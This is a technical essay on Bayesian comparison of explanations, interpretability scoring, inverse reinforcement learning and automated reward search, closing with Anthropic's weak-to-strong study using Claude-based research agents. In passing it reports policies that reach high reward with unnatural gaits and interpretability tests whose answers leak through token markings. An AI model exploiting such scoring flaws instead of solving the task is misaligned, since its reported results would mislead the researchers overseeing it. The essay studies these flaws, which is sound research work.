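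The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if A is true than if B is.

Suppose theory favours A by 10 to 1, but each new observation is 1.2 times as probable under B. If the observations are independent, their Bayes factors multiply:

| Observations | 0 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of A to B | 10 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.93 to 1 | 0.09 to 1 |

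A loses its lead at the 13th observation. A stronger prior doesn't delay this by much. With prior odds of 100 to 1, A would keep its lead until the 26th observation, and with odds of 1,000 to 1, until the 38th. So a prior can keep a theory ahead through a short run of bad results but not through steady evidence against it. These counts assume that the observations are independent. Thirteen near-copies of one observation should count about once, and a search that counts them separately will drop the theory too early.

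### Why flexible explanations pay a price

An explanation with adjustable parameters θ doesn't give the data a single probability. Its marginal likelihood is the average over all parameter values, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand:

P(D | m) = ∫ P(D | θ, m) p(θ | m) dθ

For example, explanation A might predict that a feature activates on 80% of French prompts. Explanation B predicts only that it activates on some fixed share of them, with every share from 0 to 100% equally plausible. The feature then activates on 18 of 20 French prompts.

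| Probability of the data | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| At the best parameter value | 0.00072 | 0.00150 |
| Averaged over all values | 0.00072 | 0.00025 |

B fits twice as well as A at its best value, 90%, but the marginal likelihood favours A by 2.9 to 1 because B also allowed for shares such as 10% and 40%. If the feature had activated on only 10 prompts, the marginal likelihood would have favoured B by 23 to 1. This penalty for flexibility is called the Occam penalty, after Occam's razor. It applies even when the prior odds are equal, so a theory that specifies a number in advance gets credit that it would never get in a ranking by best fit.

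The size of the penalty depends on the range of values B allows. If B had allowed only shares between 70 and 100%, it would have come out slightly ahead of A.

### How the Bayesian machine scientist works

Roger Guimerà, Marta Sales-Pardo and colleagues introduced the Bayesian machine scientist in 2020. It performs symbolic regression, the search for an equation that explains a set of measurements without fixing the equation's form in advance. The program stores each equation as a tree. In the tree for θ₀ + θ₁x, the plus sign is at the top, with θ₀ on one branch and the product of θ₁ and x on the other. The program makes a new equation by changing an operation or variable, adding a term, or replacing a whole branch.

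It then compares equations by description length, which Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, approximate as

L(m) = −ln p(m) − ln P(D | m, θ̂) + ((k + 1)/2) ln N

Here p(m) is the equation's prior probability, θ̂ is the best-fitting set of parameter values, k is the number of parameters and N is the number of data points. The last two terms approximate the marginal likelihood. Length is measured in nats, and an equation one nat shorter is about 2.7 times as probable. With 100 data points, an extra parameter adds 2.3 nats, so it has to make the data at least ten times as probable to offset the added length.

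The prior comes from a collection of existing formulas:

p(m) ∝ exp[−Σ(αₒnₒ + βₒnₒ²)]

The sum runs over operations such as addition and sine, and nₒ is how often operation o appears in the equation. Guimerà and colleagues set α and β so that the average number of each operation, and its variation, match those in the collection. This prior favours equations that use operations about as often as equations in the collection do. It contains no theory of the system that produced the measurements, so a physicist with an argument for a particular equation would have to add that argument to the prior. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo note that the method can take priors of this kind.

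The Bayesian machine scientist samples equations, whereas a greedy search would keep only the shortest. It always moves to a new equation that is shorter, and moves to one that is d nats longer with a probability of about exp(−d), or 14% for two nats. Over a long run, it visits each equation in proportion to its posterior probability, so an equation three nats behind the best gets about 5% as many visits. GRACE similarly draws reward functions at random, but it also deletes the least fit programs after each round. The Bayesian machine scientist never rules out an equation permanently, although a short run may miss a good equation that is many steps away.

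### Tests on known equations

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compared the program with the default settings of PySR, a popular tool that evolves equations. They generated data from the line y = −2.3 + 4.1x, with 10, 100 or 1,000 points and four levels of noise. Both programs found the line when there was little noise. With a lot of noise, PySR returned much more complicated curves, even for large datasets. The Bayesian machine scientist sometimes returned an equation simpler than the line, but the resulting error was very small compared with the noise.

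They then used a constant, y = 31. The Bayesian machine scientist identified it in all 12 combinations of data size and noise, and PySR in none. The test was easy for the Bayesian program because its prior already ranks constants among the most probable equations. PySR couldn't have passed, because it selects the equation at which added complexity improves the fit most, and that can never be the simplest equation on its list.

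### When noise hides the true equation

In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) asked how much noise the method can tolerate. For one equation, they generated 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. Up to a noise level of about 0.6, the true equation always had the shortest description. Above 2, some other equation had a shorter description in nearly every dataset, and above about 3 the program returned mostly trivial equations such as constants.

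They estimated the threshold by finding the noise level at which a constant becomes as good a description as the true equation:

s = σ / √(exp[(2Δ + (k − 1) ln N)/N] − 1)

σ is the standard deviation of the true equation's values over the observed range, and Δ is the number of nats by which the prior favours the constant. This is an upper bound, since some third equation may overtake the true one sooner. The threshold rises without limit as data accumulate.

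The formula also gives the value of a good theory in data points. For an equation with three parameters, σ = 1, Δ = 20 and 100 observations, the threshold is 1.25. A correct theory that raises the equation's prior probability 22,000-fold reduces Δ to 10 and raises the threshold to 1.72. About 72 more observations would have the same effect. Collecting more data is probably better than arguing over the prior when data are easy to get. A theory helps much more when data are hard to get, but it is also hard to find out that the theory is false when the data are noisy enough for it to be useful.

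Near the threshold, several quite different equations often have almost the same description length. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo report that this seems normal for real datasets and recommend keeping the whole distribution over equations instead of choosing one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes the same for a safer kind of AI, which would average the predictions of all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A theory with low probability then still affects the predictions without needing a reserved place.

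### AI-Descartes: checking equations against theory

*AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) uses theory directly. Its system first uses symbolic regression to produce equations that fit the data. An automated theorem prover then tries to derive each equation from axioms that describe the background theory. If it can't derive an equation, the system measures how far that equation's predictions are from those of the equation that does follow from the axioms.

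One test used measurements of how much methane sticks to a mica surface at different pressures. The equation p/(0.00927p + 0.0759) follows from the chemist Irving Langmuir's theory of the process and had a relative error of 0.180. A ranking by fit alone would have chosen a rival equation with an error of 0.063, but that equation doesn't follow from the theory and gives an impossible negative amount of gas at pressures below about 0.41.

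For the orbits of binary stars, the three candidate equations had errors of 0.0023, 0.0032 and 0.0058. The equation with the largest error was almost exactly Kepler's third law and the only one that depended correctly on both masses and the distance.

AI-Descartes assumes that its axioms are complete and correct, though the data provide some protection against false ones. In a test on moving clocks, Cornelio and colleagues replaced the constant speed of light with a Newtonian assumption, and none of the equations that fit the data agreed with the altered theory.

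In AI-Descartes, theory can protect a candidate only after it has been proposed. As *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) points out, the system generates equations from data and applies the theory only afterwards. In the clock test, symbolic regression never proposed Einstein's formula, so the theorem prover could not select it. The successor system, AI-Hilbert, uses the data and the axioms together from the start. Neither approach carries over easily to alignment, where hardly any theory is precise enough for a theorem prover.

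### How interpretability scores mislead

In automated interpretability, one language model explains a neuron or feature, and another uses the explanation to predict when that neuron or feature activates. The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) identifies two dominant scoring systems. OpenAI's 2023 system predicts the strength of activation on every token (a word or part of a word) and correlates the predictions with the real values. Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, uses simpler yes-or-no questions and costs about 150 times less.

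Some scores can't tell a correct explanation from one that is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that activates on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Recall, the share of activating images that fit the explanation, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of matching images that activate the neuron, is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only 5 of the 18 measures they tested reliably penalised explanations that were too broad or too narrow. A likelihood would also reject "animal", which wrongly predicts activity on the bear, monkey and flamingo, but only if the test includes those images.

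The way a test is built can also reveal its answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored tests of 500 features from GPT-2 small. In these tests, a language model reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. This rule used information about how many marks the inactive passages had, but a rule without that information still scored 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

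A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence for an explanation, but the explanations still have some value. When Chen removed the cues, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when given the right explanation and at 0.013 when given a shuffled one. Chen also found no proof that published rankings are wrong.

Rankings are sensitive to noise. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features on different random draws of example texts. On three of four measures, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss the instability. Rival explanations of a single feature may be easier to rank, because scoring them on the same texts cancels some of the noise.

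Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained and random models. Scores are also similar when the model is trained but parts of the SAE are random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed important parts of SAEs at or near random values, and the features still scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens. Such features are easy to describe correctly, which may partly explain the random models' scores.

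### What a prior would change

Correlation and accuracy aren't likelihoods, so a search can't multiply them by prior odds. It first has to use each explanation to assign every prompt a probability of activation. Suppose a true explanation would predict activation correctly on 82% of prompts. Each prompt that one explanation gets right and its rival gets wrong then multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. On a test with 24 prompts, like the one in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's study, a 10 to 1 prior would outweigh a rival's lead of one prompt but not of two.

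If 100 prompts are independent, an explanation that gets 84 right has a Bayes factor of 430 over a theory-backed one that gets 80 right, and a 10 to 1 prior for the theory-backed explanation hardly matters. If the prompts are so alike that they are only as informative as 25 independent ones, the Bayes factor falls to 4.6 and the theory-backed explanation stays ahead by 2.2 to 1. Given how much scores vary between draws of texts, a search should probably discount its evidence in this way before using it to overrule a theory.

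A prior that assigns a lower probability for each added clause would also discourage explanations that grow to fit the examples. The marginal likelihood doesn't penalise "French, or recipes, or dates" for its extra parts, because the text of an explanation has no numerical parameters to average over. But a prior based on familiar explanations, like the one based on familiar formulas, would count against a theory that proposes something new.

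A prior cannot correct a biased test, because each additional prompt adds more of the same bias. A prior that favours the true explanation only delays the point at which a false one outranks it.

### When every explanation is false

Posterior odds compare only the explanations on the list. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo guarantee that the method finds the true equation with enough data, assuming that equation is among the candidates. If it isn't, the search assigns increasing probability to the least bad false explanation as data accumulate.

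Suppose the two explanations that got 84 and 80 prompts right disagree on 20 prompts, and the better one is right on 12 of them. If the better one were true, it should be right on about 16 of the 20, and it would get 12 or fewer right only about 2% of the time. Both explanations are therefore probably false, even though the odds between them are 430 to 1.

The search therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on the competition. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence for an explanation only if it beats the score of every rule that ignores the explanation and a shuffled explanation's score does not. AI-Descartes has a similar safeguard. If none of its candidates follows from the theory, it reports that it needs more data or constraints instead of promoting the best fit. If the winner fails a check like these, that is a good reason to reopen the comparison with a theory-backed explanation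 that came second.

### Choosing the next test

A posterior gives the probability of each explanation, but the search also needs something like πBO's acquisition function to choose what to test next. The most useful experiment is usually one where the leading explanations predict different results. If one explanation of a feature is "French" and the other is "informal French", more informal French prompts won't distinguish them, but a few formal French prompts might.

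An improbable explanation can thus be worth testing next. Suppose a theory has a 10% chance of being right, a decisive test uses 1 unit of resources, and learning that the theory is right would be worth 20 units. The test's expected gain is 2 units, twice what it uses. Another test of an explanation that already has a 90% probability may use just as much and change nothing. However, this calculation assumes that a decisive test exists. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible test, the Bayes factor stays at 1 and the prior odds never change.

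## Inferring rewards from behaviour: when the data cannot choose

Attempts to explain what someone wants often produce several explanations that no test can tell apart. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action. It then finds a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from the behaviour of an expert, usually a person. Alignment researchers are interested in IRL because people find it hard to write down everything they want from an AI system.

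Many rewards fit the same behaviour. The simplest, a reward of 0 for every outcome, fits any behaviour because every policy collects the same total. Doubling every reward or adding 5 to each one leaves the best policy unchanged. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, describes the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. To pick one, Ng and Russell used two sensible rules that don't come from the behaviour itself. They looked for a reward under which the observed policy clearly beats the alternatives and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they penalised large rewards so that most situations end up with a reward of zero.

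### A posterior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave each reward a probability instead of choosing one. Their posterior is

P(R | O) = (1/Z′) · exp(α Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) · P(R)

O is the record of the expert's behaviour, a list of situations sᵢ and the actions aᵢ taken in them. Q*(s, a, R) is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards. The number α expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, and at 0 the expert chooses at random. P(R) is the prior, and Z′ makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The paper treats Z′ as a constant, but part of it varies with R, because the probabilities of the available actions must also sum to 1 under each reward.)

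Suppose someone chooses tea nine times out of ten and coffee once. One candidate reward gives 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, and another gives 0 for both. With α at 2, the first predicts tea 88% of the time and the second 50%, so the choices favour the first by about 39 to 1. The constant reward fits worse only because the model assumes that the person usually picks the better action. Even with that assumption, a reward of 6 for tea and 5 for coffee makes the same predictions as 1 and 0, and so does a reward of 2 and 0 if α is 1.

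The choice between rewards that fit the data equally well has to depend on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a prior peaked at zero when most situations probably don't matter, and a prior that favours high rewards in only a few situations when the expert is pursuing a goal. For adventure games, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring situations, since whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure behind it.

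They also proved that Ng and Russell's method gives the single most probable reward under a prior peaked at zero, if the expert acts optimally and the whole policy is known. Ng and Russell's rule for choosing among equally good fits was therefore equivalent to a prior belief that rewards near zero are more likely.

### A reward and its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer from an expert's behaviour when the expert's rationality is also unknown. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a planner that turns a reward into a policy, with all the person's biases included. The observer sees only the resulting policy.

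Take a person who has two actions, to accept a cigarette or to decline it, and who always accepts. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for accepting | Reward for declining |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Accepts whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Wants the higher reward but gives in to cravings | 0 | 1 |

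All four explanations predict acceptance every time, so the Bayes factor between any two of them is always 1. A researcher who starts with odds of 3 to 1 for the craving explanation over the first will still have those odds after a million observations. The choice matters in practice because an assistant designed around the first explanation would offer cigarettes, and one designed around the fourth would hide them.

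For the first two rows, observing the person in other situations doesn't help either, because picking the option with the lowest −R is the same as picking the one with the highest R, whatever the options are. Averaging over the posterior, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, makes matters worse, because if R and −R are equally probable, their average is 0 and every action looks equally good.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argued in three steps that this doesn't help:

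1. Any pair that fits can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into an empty explanation, such as "does this whatever the reward" or "gets a reward for doing exactly this". These pairs are therefore among the simplest. Putting a minus sign on both the planner and the reward is also a small change, so R and −R are about equally complex.
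3. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to specify which quirks are biases and how strong each one is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The third step is a conjecture, and critics have attacked it. Showing that the reasonable pair is complex doesn't establish the conjecture, since human behaviour is complex too. If people really do act on something like wants and plans, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both. The empty explanations would then have to include that program and would be slightly longer. Critics also say the argument proves too much, because it would equally prevent physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions.

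Armstrong answers the second objection by saying that physicists mainly need to predict what happens, while IRL needs the split itself. An observer can predict every cigarette a person smokes without knowing whether the person wants it. This answer is convincing for prediction, but physicists also use the split to work out what would have happened under other conditions. The first objection is stronger. It leaves open whether the reasonable pair is the simplest, and no one has measured the pairs' lengths.

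Even if the critics are right, the reasonable pair may be only a few bits simpler than its opposite. If the minus signs add 10 bits, a prior that halves a candidate's probability for each extra bit favours R by about 1,000 to 1. But in a programming language with a built-in command for finding the lowest value and none for the highest, the prior could favour −R instead, because of a feature of the language that has nothing to do with what the person wants.

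Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply them. The smoker's answer to "Do you want to quit?" is also behaviour, and someone who always picks the lower reward might give a misleading answer. But if we assume that people usually answer such questions honestly, the answer can separate the first row from the fourth. This assumption seems milder than assuming that people always do what they want.

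### Which rewards a new test can separate

Once researchers fix an assumption about the planner, they can work out which rewards remain tied. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put two rewards in the same class if a source of data would look the same under both, even with unlimited data. The classes depend on the source:

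| Source of data | Differences it can't detect |
|---|---|
| An expert who always acts optimally and shows every optimal action | Any that leave the optimal actions unchanged |
| An expert who makes worse choices less often | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between outcomes of one action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting point, and rewards for unreachable steps |
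| Noisy comparisons of any parts of runs | Rewards for impossible steps |

Potential shaping gives each situation s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, the kitchen has a potential of 10 and the hall has a potential of 0. Moving from the hall to the kitchen adds 9 to the reward, and moving back on the next step subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9. The round trip adds nothing, so the expert has no reason to behave differently.

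Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. In the usual model of noise, a person picks the better of two runs 73% of the time if it is worth one unit more and 88% if it is worth two. A person who never made mistakes would pick it every time in both cases, so their choices would not show the size of the difference. Noisy choices show it only if people's real mistakes follow the model.

Skalse and colleagues point out that a tie is harmless when every reward in the class leads to the same result in use. If the goal is only to act optimally in the same environment, most sources of data are good enough. But a tie can cause problems when the environment changes. For example, a gamble might end in outcome A or B with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 5 for A and −3 for B. The gamble is worth 1 on average under both rewards, so an expert who could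 take a certain 2 instead declines it in either case. If the chance of A rises to 80%, the gamble is still worth 1 under the first reward but 3.4 under the second. The expert now accepts it only under the second reward, so its choice distinguishes the two.

An AI system that learned the wrong one of these rewards would act correctly until the odds changed. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for rewards that depend on both an action and its outcome. If shifting reward between outcomes would not change the data, the learned reward may assign any value to an action whose outcomes have different odds in a new environment.

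They also showed that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each reveals differences that the other doesn't. Within one environment, most sources miss similar differences, so observing the expert in several environments is more promising. Observing a second expert can also work. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives an example with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, in which two experts share a reward but discount the future at different rates. Their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. None of these methods separates R from −R when the planner is unknown.

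### Eureka and GRACE: language models that search for rewards

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 16 reward programs at a time for simulated robots. Their system trained a policy with each program and scored the policy on the task itself, for example by how often the robot succeeded. The best program in the batch went into the next prompt with feedback on its training, and the other 15 were not used again. Five rounds in each of five runs gave 400 candidates per task. The resulting rewards did better than human-written ones on 83% of the 29 tasks.

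Eureka isn't IRL, because it has access to a score for the task. GRACE, the reward search by Sapora and colleagues, has only records of behaviour. It computes a program's fitness as

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_other[log(1 − D(s))]

D(s) is the probability, according to reward r, that situation s comes from the expert's records rather than the others. The program affects its fitness only through the values it gives to recorded situations, so two programs that agree on all of these values have the same fitness, however much they disagree on other situations.

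GRACE usually maintains a population of 20 programs over 100 generations, so it generates about 2,000 programs and returns one. In BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds, eight expert records per task were enough to find programs that ranked every expert situation above every non-expert one, including in held-out records. On most of the 20 tasks, agents trained on these programs did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, or better. One exception was the task of opening the door that matches a key, where agents trained on the program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for those trained on the true reward. So a perfect fit didn't guarantee a good reward, although the program may have been correct but hard to learn from.

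Some programs were definitely wrong. In a task that required opening two doors in a given order, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order. In another that required moving two balls to different rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up the balls and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that such errors are easy to fix by adding a relevant record of failure. For example, a record of someone opening the doors in the wrong order would lower the first program's fitness without lowering that of a correct program.

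GRACE can produce such records itself by training an agent on its best program and adding the agent's behaviour to the non-expert records. An agent that gets the same reward for either order will probably open the doors in the wrong order at some point. Sapora and colleagues used this step on robot tasks but not in BabyAI. GRACE also trains an agent only on the top program, so it doesn't test a tied rival in the same way.

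Many other searches discard most of what they find. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) examined 684 candidates from a tree search over rewards for seven robot tasks, and 77% neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Their own system keeps every program, training curve and error message in files that an agent can consult. Its average success rate on ten such tasks was 29.9% higher than the average of the existing methods they tried. The agent also plans its own search, so the saved history explains only part of the improvement. Still, recording a rejected candidate takes almost no resources compared with training a policy on it.

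A task score doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares reward searches under matched conditions, describes simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl. Nine learned policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but both human raters found all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, so nobody could tell these behaviours from walking by the score alone.

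### Tie-breaks as hidden priors

Suppose GRACE ends with 20 programs that fit the two-door records perfectly. Eighteen ignore the order of the doors and two respect it, so choosing at random gives a 10% chance of a correct program. The 18-to-2 split only reflects how often the language model writes each kind of program, so it is not evidence about the expert.

Other tie-breaking rules are no more neutral. Eureka replaces its best reward only when a new one scores strictly higher, so a tie favours the earlier program, which is probably the more familiar idea. Preferring the shorter program, as FunSearch does among programs with identical scores, would favour ignoring the order, because checking it takes extra code. Each rule acts as a prior weight that no one chose on the merits of the candidates. Tie-breaking rules can also distort comparisons between searches, which is one reason *A Bird's-Eye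 View of Iterative Reward Design* uses the same ranking code for methods with the same selection rule.

A better approach is to run the tied programs on invented records, group those that rank the records in the same way, and keep one program from each group. In the two-door example this gives two groups, which take two of the 20 places and leave 18 for new candidates. The method resembles Rainbow Teaming's archive, except that the groups come from disagreements between candidates rather than from axes chosen in advance. The search could also use these disagreements to choose the next test, in this case by showing a person a run with the doors opened in the wrong order and asking whether it counts as a success.

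How finely to divide the candidates depends on how people will use the reward. R and 2R can share a place if the goal is only to find the best policy. The two rewards for the gamble can share a place only if its odds will never change. If the candidates differ in many small ways, there could be more groups than places, and the search should then give priority to the groups where a wrong choice would do the most harm.

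Reserving a place for −R alongside R would achieve nothing while the planner is unknown, because no result could be evidence for one over the other. Researchers have to choose between them by stating an assumption that others can dispute, such as "people usually try to get what they want".

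## Anthropic's April 2026 study: assigning a research direction to each agent

Researchers can also build their assumptions into a search before it starts, by telling each agent where to look. In the weak-to-strong study that Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave nine AARs each a different research direction and let them decide how to pursue it. This reserved a share of the work for every direction without protecting any specific idea. The team has some evidence that assigning specific ideas works worse.

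### Weak-to-strong supervision

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without being able to check all their answers. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small version of this problem, with a weak model standing in for the people. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, and this model becomes the teacher. The teacher then labels new examples, making many mistakes, and researchers train a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also train a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling, the best result they could have hoped for. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

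PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

Researchers hope that the student already has most of the ability it needs, so that even poor labels can bring it out. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which introduced the measure, reports that the largest students often recovered more than half the gap on standard language tasks. Students usually recovered only about a tenth when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Wen and colleagues ran their search on this harder kind of task.

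### The agents' results

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, so a training run took less than two hours. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own isolated workspace. The agents posted findings on a shared forum and uploaded their code for the others to use. They could not see the correct labels, only the PGR that the scoring server returned.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. With the accuracies in the example above, those scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The researchers had fewer hours and kept to existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, so the two scores aren't an equal comparison of research skill.

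One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a pattern in the student's internal activity that separates better answers from worse ones without using any labels. It gives more weight to the teacher's labels where they agree with this pattern. It then adjusts the student to make the same choice when the two answers swap places. Wen and colleagues say that agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had used their expectations as prior weights, the search would have spent less time on those directions.

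The server accepted unlimited submissions, so the agents were choosing methods by their scores on the same test that produced the 0.97. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this test was a validation set and so wasn't held out in the usual sense. It did include examples from different sources than the training data.

As a stricter check, the researchers applied two of the methods to new tasks, changing the settings where needed but not the methods. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human-tuned score for code. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

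The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect their way of eliciting the larger model's own preferences was too crude, because it asked only for a one-token choice between A and B. Because the trial tested only one method and one way of asking, it gives little evidence about whether the agents' other methods would work at that scale.

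### Different directions against a shared prompt

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents to test whether the assigned directions mattered. In the directed team, each agent's prompt included a different short, deliberately vague suggestion for where to start. One was to use interpretability tools, and another was to consider reweighting the training data. A third, quoted by Clark (2026) in the AI newsletter *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which draws out what a model knows without using labels. The undirected team received no suggestions.

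The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected team reached almost three times the human-tuned score, or a little below 0.69.

Assigning directions works as a quota on starting points. With 800 hours split evenly, each direction gets about 89 hours, enough for more than 40 two-hour training runs, so an untuned idea could be developed a lot. By comparison, T-MAP's grid of attacks averaged fewer than five prompts per cell. But agents could later leave their assigned direction, and they could read everything the others had posted, whereas FunSearch keeps the programs on different islands apart.

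Each condition had only one team, and agents that read one another's findings aren't independent trials, so the number of agents overstates the sample size. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes this point about agents that write research proposals together, treating each proposal as a product of the group's shared history. One lucky discovery can raise the scores of a whole team. The gap between the teams was large, but another pair of teams might have produced a much smaller one.

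The suggestions gave the directed team information as well as variety. Wen and colleagues don't report results for a team whose agents all started from the same good suggestion, or for one whose agents got different suggestions picked at random, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from spreading the agents out and how much from pointing some of them in promising directions.

### Idea entropy

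To measure how widely the agents were exploring, the team had Claude sort every proposed method into one of eleven families. They include self-training (in which the student learns from its own predictions), ensembles, data filtering and a catch-all "other". At each step, the team calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current families:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. Suppose six of the nine agents work on self-training, two on ensembles and one on data filtering. The shares are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11, and they contribute 0.39, 0.48 and 0.35 bits, for a total of 1.22 bits. Two to the power of H gives the number of equally popular families that would have the same entropy, here 2.3.

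| How nine agents are spread | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of families |
|---|---|---|
| All in one family | 0 | 1 |
| Six, two and one | 1.22 | 2.3 |
| Three, three and three | 1.58 | 3 |
| Nine different families | 3.17 | 9 |

The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training. Wen and colleagues call this narrowing entropy collapse. The directed agents stayed spread out, even while reading about one another's successes. This is more informative than their initial spread, which their different prompts almost guaranteed.

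Entropy depends on how ideas are grouped into families. If all loss functions count as one family, nine agents testing nine unrelated loss functions would score 0 bits. Nine agents with hopeless ideas would score 3.17 bits if each idea came from a different family. High entropy makes it more likely that some agent is working in the family a theory recommends, but it doesn't show that any agent is testing the theory.

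### Does variety improve results?

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) had already looked for a link between the variety of an agent's ideas and its success in a much larger study, *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* They collected 11,000 trajectories, or complete records of an agent's attempt at a task, from agents using six language models on 75 machine-learning competition tasks. They measured variety by the entropy of the types of model that an agent planned to train in its first few ideas (up to five) for each task.

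Entropy correlated at 0.57 with the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned a medal in the original competition, and at 0.72 with a score that also counts smaller improvements. But the results fall into two clusters, with agents built on three OpenAI models (o3 and the two open-weight models) doing better than agents built on three other models. A better language model may propose more varied ideas and also write better code, so the correlation could appear even if variety had no effect.

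The controlled test is better evidence because it used one language model, DeepSeek R1, throughout. The normal prompts included instructions to take a different approach each time and to propose increasingly complex ideas. The altered prompts replaced these with an instruction to propose ideas similar to the earlier ones. Over 22 tasks with ten runs each, the medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

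Around half of this fall came from two tasks, both about text normalisation (converting written text to its spoken form). The agents with the altered prompts kept trying to use the T5 model, couldn't get it to work and ran out of time. Agents with the normal prompts sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to fall back on. Variety therefore helped partly by making up for agents' limited coding ability. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as agents improve, and think variety may then matter more for exploring the possible solutions.

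The test shows that making agents repeat themselves does harm, but not that more variety than usual would help. The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no effect on the medal rate.

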